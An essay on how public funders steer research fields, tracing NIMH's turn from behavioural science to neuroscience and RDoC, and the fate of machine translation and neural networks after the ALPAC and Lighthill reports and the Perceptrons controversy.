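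Low scores for dissenting proposals don't show that a panel is biased against them, because those proposals might be worse. A better test would compare the results of conventional and dissenting proposals that barely won funding. Suppose a panel funds conventional projects that have at least a 50% chance of producing a sound result, but requires a 70% chance from dissenting ones. Among the projects that barely qualify, about 50% of the conventional and 70% of the dissenting ones should succeed. If the panel uses the same standard for both, the two rates should be about equal.

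The comparison has to focus on projects near the funding cut-off, because if most conventional proposals are excellent, their average result could be better than that of the unconventional ones even when the panel is unfair. It should also account for the value of each success, since an unusual project with a 10% chance of success may be worth funding if that success would change the field. Few such projects succeed, so a convincing test would need many grants and many years.

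The test also needs a measure of success that does not depend on the field's approval. Replication by an independent laboratory, an accurate prediction or a treatment that works would be better than citations. The study of scientists' deaths avoids part of the problem. A death changes who leads a subfield but not the evidence for its theories, so if researchers then take up different questions, evidence alone did not determine their earlier choice. But that study also relies on citations to judge whether the new work was better.

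A grant panel can narrow a field even if its reviewers are unbiased. Suppose a disease has two possible explanations, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance, and a panel has ten grants to award. If the panel scores each proposal by its chance of being right, proposals based on the first explanation will win all ten grants, leaving a 30% chance that every funded project rests on the wrong explanation. The tenth project on the likelier explanation may also add much less than the first project on the other. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot account for this, so someone at the agency has to consider the whole set of grants before deciding which to fund.

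## How the National Institute of Mental Health changed what was studied

A funding agency can spread its grants across rival explanations or concentrate them on one. The leaders of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) have faced this choice several times. In its early decades the institute funded almost every branch of psychology. It later favoured the biology of the brain, and from 2004 it withdrew support from much of its behavioural research. Thomas Insel, its director from 2002 to 2015, eventually concluded that the work he had championed had done little for patients.

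### Broad psychology, 1947 to 1980

The first research grant under the 1946 Act went to a psychologist, Winthrop Kellogg, for work on the nature of learning, according to NIMH's *Celebrating 75 Years*. Over the next two decades the institute supported much research with no obvious connection to illness. *Psychology and the National Institute of Mental Health* (Pickren and Schneider, 2005) collects historical essays on the institute's support for animal behaviour, psychotherapy and community psychology. One essay calls the period the golden age of American academic psychology.

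*Basic Behavioral Science Enhances Nation's Mental Health*, a 1990s column from the Association for Psychological Science, says that NIMH regarded psychology as the basic science for mental health. The association represents research psychologists and had an interest in saying so, but a good example supports the claim. In the 1960s NIMH supported the research by Aaron Beck and Albert Ellis that led to cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to recognise and change distorted ways of thinking. Insel later called psychologists' research on learning and memory a foundation of this therapy, in an interview for the association's *Opportunities for Psychological Scientists at the National Institute of Mental Health*.

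Social research grew for political reasons. After President Johnson promised to apply science to social problems, NIMH set up centres in the mid-1960s to study crime and delinquency, suicide and urban problems, as well as schizophrenia. An NIH almanac lists rape, ageing and natural disasters among the later subjects. In 1970 NIMH opened a centre for the mental health of minority groups after Black psychiatrists demanded one.

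The institute also funded biological research throughout. In 1956 it opened a centre to organise large trials of psychiatric drugs. In 1970 one of its own scientists, Julius Axelrod, shared a Nobel Prize for showing how nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger after releasing it. His discovery led to the antidepressants known as selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs).

NIMH's *Appropriations History* records how much the institute spent on outside research, including research training and contracts, but does not break that spending down by topic.

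| Fiscal year | Outside research ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.8 |
| 1957 | 10.6 |
| 1967 | 111.0 |
| 1977 | 97.3 |
| 1982 | 112.4 |
| 1989 | 282.2 |
| 1998 | 611.1 |
| 2003 | 1,135.9 |

Spending rose tenfold between 1957 and 1967, so NIMH could start funding research on crime or urban problems without taking money from animal behaviour. That became much harder in the following decade, when spending fell by 12% while consumer prices rose by about 80%.

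### The biological turn

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration had NIMH stop funding social research that was not directly connected to mental illness. The institute's spending on outside research fell from $128 million in 1980 to $112 million in 1982. It passed its 1980 level by 1984 and had more than doubled by 1989, but by then the institute defined its job more narrowly.

NIMH's leaders also sought political support for neuroscience. The advisory councils of NIMH and of NIH's neurological institute wrote reports recommending more brain research, and NIMH's director, Lewis Judd, worked with members of Congress to have the 1990s named the "Decade of the Brain". President George H. W. Bush signed the declaration in July 1989. An agency can thus help create the political demand it later cites as its reason for changing course.

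Psychologists resisted with reports of their own. One NIMH task force spent two years documenting advances in behavioural science and asked for more investigator-initiated grants. They had some support in Congress. According to *NIH behavioral and social sciences research support* (2017), a Senate committee recommended in 1990 that behavioural and social research receive about 10% of NIH's budget, because behaviour might contribute to half of all premature deaths.

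Many psychologists took up biological methods themselves. According to an undated NIMH statement published by the Association for Psychological Science, psychologists and other behavioural scientists led most of the institute's grants in neuroscience as well as in behavioural science. Counting psychologists among the grant holders would therefore miss much of the change.

The earliest clear figures on how NIMH divided its money come from *Hitting the Bricks*, a 2005 magazine article from the Association for Psychological Science. In 2003 NIMH spent about $400 million of its $1.3 billion budget on basic research. About $40 million, or 10% of basic research spending and 3% of the whole budget, went to basic behavioural research, which studies how people and animals learn, think, feel and interact. NIMH was still the largest federal supporter of such work.

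### The 2004 reorganisation

Insel, a psychiatrist who had studied the neurobiology of social behaviour in animals, became NIMH's director in 2002, a year before the doubling of NIH's budget ended. In late 2003 NIMH asked a group of outside scientists to review its basic research. Their May 2004 report recommended more translational research, which turns basic findings into treatments. Peter Salovey of Yale, a member of the group, said the report also reaffirmed the place of basic behavioural science at NIMH. Harold Pashler, another member, recalled that the group agreed almost unanimously that purely behavioural studies were often the most illuminating, and that adding brain measurements was expensive and sometimes not much help.

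The reorganisation took effect on 1 October 2004. NIMH expanded its programme for outside research from three divisions to five, abolished the branch for basic behavioural research and split its work among several of the divisions. Just before the change, Agres reported in *NIMH shifts research priorities* that psychologists feared their main source of federal money was drying up. Insel said he wanted to "nudge" the field towards biology and public health, not squash it.

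Review panels, known as study sections, kept some of their power over funding because NIMH would still fund every proposal that scored in the best 12% of its study section. Staff could choose among proposals between the 12th and 20th percentiles according to the new priorities.

But staff could also influence who applied. Wendy Wood, a psychologist at Duke University, asked a programme officer about renewing her grant on habits and self-control. She learned that NIMH had minimal interest in her research and now mainly wanted studies of patients, not college students. Several researchers reported similar advice about research on stereotyping and prejudice. Success rates do not capture the effect of such conversations because they count only submitted proposals.

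Some researchers adjusted their proposals instead. Valerie Purdie-Vaughns, a first-year professor at Yale, emphasised connections between race, crime and mental health in her first NIMH application, although she had only "dabbled" in that area before. Her case falls somewhere between relabelling and a real change of topic.

Insel answered his critics in the Association for Psychological Science's *Behavioral Research at NIMH*. NIMH expected to fund about 559 new research projects in 2005, down from 630 the year before, and to cut their budgets by 15–20% on average. It would therefore judge proposals by their relevance to its mission, prospects of rapid progress and originality. He wrote that basic behavioural studies did not have to include patients or brain measurements, but that those that drew on biology or led towards treatment would have priority. Seven of the 11 researchers the critics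 had named still had NIMH grants. NIMH was also funding Robert Rescorla's study of how animals unlearn a response, which is relevant to anxiety disorders.

Insel also cited pressure from Congress. He told the association's magazine that congressional staff constantly asked him about particular diseases and never about basic research. His critics replied that the institute's legal mission, last authorised in 1992, explicitly included the psychological and social influences on behaviour. Insel expected Congress to revise that wording.

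### Diagnosis by symptom list

Insel also wanted to change how researchers classified mental illness. American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). For each disorder, it lists symptoms and the number a patient must have. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Patients can meet this requirement with 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two patients with five symptoms each may share only one.

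A diagnostic category that mixes several illnesses can hide a real biological difference. Suppose depression is four illnesses, each affecting a quarter of patients, and a blood test detects one of them perfectly. The test would be positive in only 25% of people with the diagnosis, so researchers who judged it against the manual would probably discard it. If NIMH and the journals expect every study to use the manual's categories, researchers will have difficulty discovering that the categories are the problem.

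The manual may also separate conditions that belong together. In the Good Science Project's essay *Mental Health at NIH*, Stuart Buck, who directs the research-reform group, notes that the manual lists a dozen anxiety diagnoses. He cites an analysis of nearly six million Danish medical records in which having any one mental disorder raised the risk of every other.

### The Research Domain Criteria

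NIMH launched its alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), around 2010. It begins with functions that everyone has and treats illness as an extreme or a failure of one or more of them. RDoC originally grouped these functions into five broad domains: negative valence (responses to threat and loss), positive valence (responses to reward), cognition, social processes, and arousal and its regulation, which includes sleep. NIMH later added a sixth, for control of movement.

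Each domain contains narrower functions, called constructs. Researchers can study a construct at several levels, which Carcone and Ruocco (2017), in *Six Years of Research*, list as genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-reports. The result is a grid, with constructs down the side and levels of measurement across the top. Two of its rows might look like this, with some of the levels left out:

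| Construct | Brain circuits | Physiology | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to acute threat | Activity in circuits that process danger | Heart rate, sweating | Freezing or avoidance | A questionnaire about fear |
| Cognitive control | Activity in the prefrontal cortex | Pupil size | Errors when a person must suppress a habit | A questionnaire about distraction |

A conventional study of panic disorder compares people who have the diagnosis with healthy people. In an RDoC study, researchers might recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, measure how strongly each person responds to threat, and test whether that response predicts who recovers, whatever their diagnosis. Researchers call work that crosses diagnostic boundaries transdiagnostic.

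In spring 2013, weeks before the fifth edition of the DSM appeared, Insel wrote on his blog that the manual's weakness was its "lack of validity". He argued that its diagnoses were based on agreement about clusters of symptoms, which in the rest of medicine would be like classifying illnesses by the nature of chest pain. He said NIMH would move its research away from the DSM's categories. In 2014 he added that NIMH would fund a clinical trial only if the trial also investigated the biological mechanism behind the treatment or the illness.

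The Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop replied that RDoC assumed every mental problem was a disorder of brain circuits and left out experience and environment. NIMH's current diagram of the framework does include environment and development. But a 2013 NIMH call for research on eating disorders, which Buck quotes, gives her objection some support. NIMH asked mainly for studies of neural circuits and other biological mechanisms. Another psychologist, Sanjay Srivastava, searched the text and found no mention of family, culture, media or body image.

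### Grants and publications after RDoC

RDoC probably changed what researchers proposed, but the evidence is somewhat indirect. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) examined 8,897 grants that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. Perlis had a language model read each title and abstract, score it on RDoC's six domains, and judge whether the project crossed diagnoses. He then scored 150 abstracts himself for each category without seeing the model's answers, and found substantial but imperfect agreement.

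About 20% of the grants were transdiagnostic, and their share rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. If the rise was steady, the share grew from roughly 10% to 30% of new grants over the 20 years. The share focused on reward rose by half a percentage point a year, while the shares focused on threat and loss, on cognition, and on social processes rose more slowly.

Perlis takes this as a sign that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC had its intended effect. But his figures average the whole period, including several years before RDoC existed. He also could see only successful applications, so scientists may have proposed more transdiagnostic work, or NIMH may have selected more of it. Some scientists may also have relabelled studies they already planned.

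The share of grants on social processes grew slightly. But Perlis classified grants by subject, not method, and a study of social behaviour can rely entirely on brain scans. His data therefore cannot test the complaint that NIMH made researchers add biology to behavioural questions. The evidence for that complaint comes from individual accounts. Buck quotes a Princeton neuroscientist who reported that a programme officer had asked a colleague to withdraw an application because it lacked a neural component and NIMH would not fund it, whatever the reviewers thought. The psychologist Kristina Olson wrote that her team had considered flying participants to Seattle for brain scans the study did not need. The scans would have added a million dollars to the cost but, she believed, made the study easier to fund.

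Researchers were slow to use the RDoC framework explicitly. Carcone and Ruocco found only 48 eligible papers that applied it in its first six years. Perlis found that transdiagnostic grants produced 2.4 more papers per grant than other grants, against an average of about 11, after adjusting for funding and other features. Their odds of producing a patent were 63% lower. Grants on social processes and reward produced fewer papers and had less citation impact than others, and those on cognition had more. None of these measures shows whether RDoC improved treatment.

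The framework also encouraged some variety. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* describes studies of one feature within a disorder, such as a weak response to reward in some forms of depression, and studies that ignore diagnosis. Several other schemes now compete with both RDoC and the DSM. One arranges symptoms in a hierarchy, another treats a disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another, and a third classifies patients by how far their illness has progressed. Three of RDoC's original five domains concern emotion, and *The Affective Science Network* suggests that RDoC may have increased interest in emotion research, but does not test the idea.

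Buck cites a 2017 report in *Nature* that the number of clinical trials funded by NIMH had fallen by 45% since the institute turned to the biological roots of disease. He adds that by 2016 basic and translational neuroscience received about 85% of the institute's funding, leaving 15% for services, programmes and interventions. The 85% includes translational work, so it cannot be compared with the 31% of the budget that went to basic research in 2003.

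### Insel's verdict and Buck's charge

In 2017, two years after leaving NIMH, Insel told *Wired* that he had spent 13 years pushing the neuroscience and genetics of mental disorders. He thought he had helped "cool scientists" publish "really cool papers", at a cost of perhaps $20 billion. But he said "I don't think we moved the needle" on suicide, hospital admissions or recovery. In a later book he noted that the suicide rate had risen by 33% while researchers studied the risk factors for suicide.

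Buck argues that one director's scientific taste created groupthink across a field, and that NIH should never have let a single person's view dominate it. He thinks most scientists in such a post should be humbler about their own ideas, however good they seem at the time.

The $20 billion figure makes the neuroscience programme look larger than it was. NIMH's total budget in Insel's early years was about $1.4 billion a year, or some $18 billion over 13 years at that rate, so his estimate must cover nearly everything the institute did, including behavioural research and clinical trials. A rising suicide rate is also a poor test of a research programme, because the rate depends on much besides research and discoveries can take decades to reach patients.

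Buck's better argument comes from the direct results of the biological work. He describes a study of 1,801 people with depression in which researchers tried 2.4 million machine-learning models on brain scans. None distinguished patients from healthy people with more than about 62% accuracy. A genetic analysis of more than 800,000 people found 87 independent variants associated with depression, which together explained at most 3.2% of the variation in who had it.

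In his 2005 reply to psychologists, Insel praised the brain-imaging research of Marcel Just, of Carnegie Mellon University, as an example of what NIMH wanted. In 2017 Just and his colleagues, with some NIMH support, reported that brain scans could identify suicidal young people with 91% accuracy. The study had only 17 suicidal participants and 17 others. Critics showed that the analysis had used its test data to choose which brain features to examine, and the paper was retracted in 2023. One retraction does not discredit brain imaging, but a director who judges new methods by their promise will sometimes back findings that do not hold up.

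### The defence of neuroscience

When Insel took over, the alternatives did not look much better. Steven Hyman, his predecessor, has said that no important new drug mechanism had emerged in psychiatry for more than four decades. NIMH had already started several large trials of existing treatments in the late 1990s, and the results were disappointing. In the largest depression trial, only about 30% of patients recovered fully on the first drug. In the schizophrenia trial, an old, inexpensive drug worked about as well as four newer ones. More trials like these might have helped doctors choose between existing treatments, but they could not have produced new ones.

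Buck cites a review of 3,782 trials that found only small benefits overall for both psychotherapy and drugs, so we cannot assume that the money would have reduced suicide if Insel had spent it on psychology. Richard Davidson, a psychologist who led part of the 2004 review, said it was no longer responsible for behavioural scientists to work as though the brain did not exist.

Insel could also claim to be attacking an orthodoxy. Most psychiatric researchers organised their studies around the DSM, and he complained that they treated it as a bible. Brain scans may have done poorly at identifying depression because they reveal little about it, as Buck thinks, or because "depression" covers several different illnesses, as Insel thought. The more useful test is whether grouping patients by an RDoC construct predicts their response to treatment better than diagnosis does. A genetic variant that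 explains almost none of the variation in depression could also still point to a good drug target.

These arguments justify a large investment in neuroscience and a search for alternatives to the DSM, but not discouraging proposals that lacked a biological measurement. Researchers might well have learned more from a first grant for a neglected line of behavioural research than from another for brain imaging. Insel himself said in the interview from around 2007 that NIMH should not become narrow or too averse to risk, but the institute made its portfolio less varied even as it took risks on individual projects.

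### Torrey's complaint

The psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey makes a different objection, that NIMH neglects treatment for people who are severely ill now. *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* (Torrey, Knable and colleagues, 2020) examined the 428 schizophrenia projects that NIMH funded in 2018, which cost $201 million, or 11.5% of its budget. Three senior psychiatrists independently judged whether each project was likely to improve patients' symptoms or quality of life within 20 years.

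All three reviewers rated 302 of the 428 projects, or 71%, as very unlikely to help. Thirty projects had at least one reviewer who thought they were likely to help, and these accounted for 5.5% of the schizophrenia money. Only five of the 428 were treatment trials. One tested an epilepsy drug, one combined amphetamine with cognitive therapy, one tested a gluten-free diet and two used electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

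The ratings are weaker evidence than the count of trials. All three reviewers had ties to advocacy groups for people with severe mental illness, and they did not define "likely" or "very unlikely". They agreed fairly well about which projects would not help but poorly about which would, and no project was rated "likely" by all three. A funder could not have used their scores to choose a better set of projects. The reviewers also could not know which basic discoveries would matter by 2038.

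NIMH funds almost no treatment trials. Torrey and colleagues want it to test cheap existing drugs for new uses, because companies have little reason to test a compound they cannot patent. They also want studies of clozapine, which they consider the most effective antipsychotic and which they say American doctors prescribe far too little. In a later paper that Buck cites, Torrey and two colleagues reported that NIMH-funded drug trials for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder at outside institutions fell by 95% between 2006 and 2023.

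The psychologists who lost support in 2004 would also have lost it under Torrey's priorities. Basic studies of college students' habits or prejudices would probably fail his 20-year test as badly as basic genetics. Insel had even justified the reorganisation by the urgent need for treatments for schizophrenia, depression and autism. Torrey and the psychologists both object to concentrating money on the biology of the brain, but they would spend it quite differently.

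### How much of the turn came from NIMH

Psychiatry would probably have become more biological even without NIMH. Lithium and chlorpromazine, the drugs that began modern psychiatric treatment, date from 1949 and 1950, when the institute had almost no research money. Chlorpromazine and another drug, meprobamate, were already on sale in the United States when NIMH opened its drug-testing centre in 1956, although NIMH's anniversary history credits the centre with spurring their discovery. NIMH's later trials helped establish how well such drugs worked.

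The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's DSM, published in 1980, gave biological research a common vocabulary. It replaced loose descriptions, many of them influenced by psychoanalysis, with lists of symptoms that two doctors could apply in the same way. Drug companies could use the new diagnoses to select patients for trials. Insurers could use them to decide what to pay for, and had a financial reason to prefer a named disorder and a standard treatment to years of open-ended therapy. Although NIMH would reject symptom lists in 2013, it had helped to make them standard by paying for a survey of five American cities that used an interview based on the DSM's criteria.

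New instruments drew researchers towards the brain as well. Some came from NIMH, where Louis Sokoloff developed a way to map the brain's use of glucose that led to brain scanning by positron emission tomography. Magnetic resonance imaging and cheap genetic sequencing owed much more to other fields. These tools would have attracted ambitious young psychologists whoever directed NIMH.

The decline in clinical trials had several causes too. *Trends in mental health clinical research* examined American trials registered between 2007 and 2018. Mental health trials with US government funding fell by 3.9% a year, compared with 2.3% for government-funded trials in other fields. Over ten years, those are falls of 33% and 21%, so most of the decline matches a trend across medicine. Industry-funded mental health trials fell much faster, by 9.6% a year. Companies had their own reasons to leave psychiatry,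 including a lack of promising new drug targets. Trials funded by universities, hospitals and other sources grew by 9.2% a year, which offset much of the loss.

NIMH's influence is clearest where it changed its rules. Its branch for basic behavioural research closed in October 2004, and programme officers told particular researchers not to apply. Neither the drug industry nor the DSM explains these changes. NIMH was also the largest federal funder of this work, so many researchers had no comparable alternative. The general medical institute at NIH had a legal mandate to support basic behavioural science but had no behavioural grants at the time. The effect of NIMH's 2014 rule on clinical trials is harder to isolate, because trials were already becoming less common.

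NIMH also spent little on research into how public policies affect mental health. This research received about 2% of the institute's money between 1993 and 2024, according to *U.S. policy research funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, 1993-2024*. The share stayed low under several directors, so one director's preferences cannot explain it.

### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

NIMH entered 2025 with a broader official agenda than Insel's. According to an NIMH announcement, the May 2024 update of its *Strategic Plan for Research* emphasised the needs of underserved groups and the use of digital technology to detect symptoms and tailor treatment. The institute also wanted to learn from patients' routine care in more community clinics, extending an approach it had developed for psychosis.

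NIMH's newer calls for proposals are mostly about treatment. Its spring newsletter lists three, which cover how to run trials of fast-acting psychiatric drugs, care for older adults with serious mental illness, and behavioural treatments for sleep problems in adolescents and young adults (NIMH, 2026). Torrey would like these more than many of the 2018 projects. But three calls are a small part of a $2.3 billion budget, and the newsletter also highlights basic studies of gene activity in the brain. NIMH plans to continue a programme for new scientists that requires no preliminary data, although their projects must address the goals of its strategic plan.

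The wider health department has its own priorities. In May 2026 its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a plan to curb overprescribing of psychiatric drugs and promote treatment without medication. In April, NIH had begun an initiative on replication, which means repeating studies to check their results. The department's agency for high-risk research has awarded $139 million to 13 teams working on new behavioural health treatments, so some of the search for therapies now takes place outside NIMH.

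NIMH has been less able to support any of these aims through new grants. It awarded 346 research project grants in 2025, down from about 600 in 2024, while applications rose by 13% and the success rate dropped from 21% to 11%. It funded only about half of the standard research grant applications that scored in the best 20%. Insel's 2004 rule would have guaranteed funding for at least three-fifths of them. NIMH now rejects more of the proposals that reviewers rate highly, and NIH's move away from paylines gives the institute's leaders more say over which ones.

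## What happens to research lines that public funders abandon

A line of research that loses its main public funder may end, continue on someone else's money, or return decades later. The psychologists who lost NIMH's support in 2004 had few comparable places to apply. Machine translation and neural networks lost much of their support in the 1960s and 1970s, yet both later became widely used. They survived because someone else wanted the work, some of it was cheap to continue, and a few trained people stayed with it. Alzheimer's disease is harder to judge. Critics say public funders gave too little money to the rivals of one theory, and nobody yet knows whether those rivals are right.

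### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By the early 1960s, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Two of its members had once worked on machine translation but become disillusioned with it, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*.

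ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated machine translation as a practical service and asked whether the government needed it. The committee found no shortage of translators. The public employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for human-corrected machine translations, compared with $33 for translations by outside contractors. A third service, staffed by part-time specialists, charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that editors generally ranked higher.

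In one test, people who read physics papers in uncorrected machine translation were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The committee wanted research on language and computers to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. By ALPAC's count, the three agencies had spent $19.8 million on machine translation and related subjects in about ten years, or roughly $2 million a year. Following the advice would therefore have increased annual spending and moved it to more basic questions.

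*A Survey of Machine Translation* (Slocum, 1985) reports that the agencies cut machine translation funding and followed ALPAC's other recommendations, except the one to increase long-term research on computational linguistics. Funding for computer processing of language also fell more generally, and researchers in the wider field blamed the machine translation projects for their losses.

ALPAC gets too much of the blame for the cuts. Agencies had been losing confidence and reducing funds for four or five years before the report, according to Nelson (1967) in *Science*. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's lost its funding in 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Air Force support fell from $2.0 million in 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965, a year before ALPAC published its report. But the report made the decline hard to reverse. Three government-funded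 projects remained in the United States in 1973, and none by late 1975.

### Who kept translating

Some scientists had found the translations useful, though they had been judged useless. Before it lost its funding, the Georgetown project had supplied systems to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and to a laboratory in Italy run by Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. Nelson found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge regularly used the uncorrected output. It was no cheaper than human translation there, but it arrived much sooner. Euratom kept the system until 1976 and Oak Ridge until at least 1979.

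Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded a company and developed Systran, a machine translation system. The US Air Force began using it in 1970, so one part of the government was buying machine translation after others had stopped funding research on it.

ALPAC had considered only American demand for translated Russian documents, and it noted that English-speaking scientists could already read most of the world's research. Canada and the European Communities, however, had to publish in more than one language. According to *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005), in 1976 a Montreal University system began translating Canadian weather reports, and the European Commission installed Systran to cope with its growing paperwork. Research also continued in France and Germany.

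A machine translation project at the University of Texas ended in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German engineering company. Jonathan Slocum, who took charge in 1979, writes in his short memoir *Later Years* that the old program was at least hundreds of thousands of lines long and needed several hours of exclusive use of a campus supercomputer. He wrote a new one that could translate a sentence in seconds, and delivered a working prototype to Siemens in 1984.

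Slocum had trained in computational linguistics but knew almost nothing about machine translation, because American universities had largely stopped discussing it. When he presented his first paper on the subject in 1980, two audience members spent the question period screaming at him. A funding cut can affect a field even after funding resumes, because students have not learned the subject and established researchers may think less of anyone who takes it up.

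ALPAC's technical judgement has held up better than its reputation. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told *Science* that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, but he was badly wrong. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the report had been unfair but the cut timely, because existing projects had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed. The Georgetown system had no real linguistic theory behind it and worked by replacing words one by one and rearranging some of them. Its programmers added fixes for each new text until the system was too complicated to improve.

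Machine translation later succeeded with different methods. Around 1990, a group at IBM published results from a system that learned to translate statistically from large collections of text, without grammatical rules. More funding in 1966 might have led to such work sooner, but it might equally have paid for another decade of word-by-word fixes.

### The Lighthill report on British AI

In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review research on artificial intelligence. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He spent 39 days on the review, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), and submitted it in 1972.

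Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as the use of computers in factories, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He considered both worthwhile, although he found disappointments in each. Category B was meant to connect the two and consisted largely of building robots, which he thought had little value of its own. He praised one category B program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, but cautioned that one success did not show that the category as a whole was succeeding.

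One of his recurring objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten possible steps at each point must examine 100 two-step sequences and a million six-step ones. A computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead in the same time, so better machines would not make it practical to try every sequence.

The council published the report in 1973 with comments by four scientists, and the collection became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, but wanted more attention to the mind's "software" than to the brain's hardware. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robotics work, rejected the report. The American computer scientist John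 McCarthy also rejected it, writing in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that most AI researchers would not recognise their field in Lighthill's categories.

Lighthill's review was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had guided Lighthill early on. He also argues that Lighthill was applying a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. A funder could therefore get roughly the verdict it expected by choosing a reviewer whose views it knew, without telling him what to write.

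British AI research slowed sharply, and many accounts treat the report as a major cause. The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain, so researchers it turned down had few alternatives at home. But the council could not affect American laboratories. When eleven researchers from four American institutions wrote to Flowers about the report in May 1973, their own work did not depend on his reply.

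AI survived at Edinburgh in a different form. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped it flourish by sidelining Michie. But he was defending his own work, and a review that year by Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had just recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. This suggests the group had kept its people but needed money. In 1983 the British government began the Alvey Programme, a large national computing effort that included AI and could build on groups like Edinburgh's.

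### The 1969 book and the neural network story

A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. The popular story is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such networks could not do much, and that funders then killed the field.

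Part of the story is true, because the simplest networks do have strict limits. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To respond when exactly one input is on, it must satisfy four conditions:

- both off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: *w*₁ > θ
- only the second on: *w*₂ > θ
- both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

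Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

Adding a middle unit *h* that responds only when both inputs are on solves the problem. An output unit that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h*, with a threshold of 0.5, then gives the right answer in all four cases. Researchers knew that extra layers helped, but they had no good general method for training them. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) treats the lack of such a method as the main obstacle to progress.

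The popular story also gets the order of events wrong, because two of the three groups Olazaran follows had left the field before the book came out in 1969. Well before then, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train networks with several layers and had turned to adaptive filters, which remove noise from signals. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) moved during the 1960s to symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules and facts, and built a robot with money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Rosenblatt remained committed to neural networks, but he died in 1971.

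Defence agencies also funded both sides. According to Communications of the ACM, the Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, and the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work. The amounts were probably very unequal. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned web history, reports that Olazaran quotes a Navy research director as saying that ARPA gave much more to symbolic AI than the Navy gave to Rosenblatt. This evidence is second-hand and includes no totals, but it fits the SRI group's decision to change subject.

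Olazaran argues that the mathematics did not settle the dispute over neural networks. Researchers could read the same results as proof that the approach was hopeless or as a reason to work on training networks with more layers. The first reading became the official history because symbolic AI had become an established field, with its own leaders and control over resources. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote that history. The concentration of money and jobs in a rival approach had made an open technical problem look settled, although no single funding decision ended the field.

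### The lean years and the Canadian programme

A few people kept working on neural networks, and they did not all depend on the same funder. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, under Longuet-Higgins, while Lighthill was preparing his report. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a method of training networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. In the paper, the three researchers thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private body, the System Development Foundation, for financial support.

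Paul Werbos described backpropagation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, twelve years before it became well known, but few people took it up. This is perhaps the best evidence that the years of scarce funding slowed the field, because a larger community might have noticed the method sooner.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has both government and private money, made Hinton a member of its first programme, on AI and robotics, which began in 1983. Hinton later said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because of a CIFAR fellowship, which let him continue his research while teaching at the University of Toronto.

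By the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion again. According to CIFAR's *Our story*, Hinton proposed a new programme to the institute. In 2004 he and collaborators including Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet won approval for Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). The programme connected researchers who already had university posts, so CIFAR could keep the group together without building laboratories or paying full salaries.

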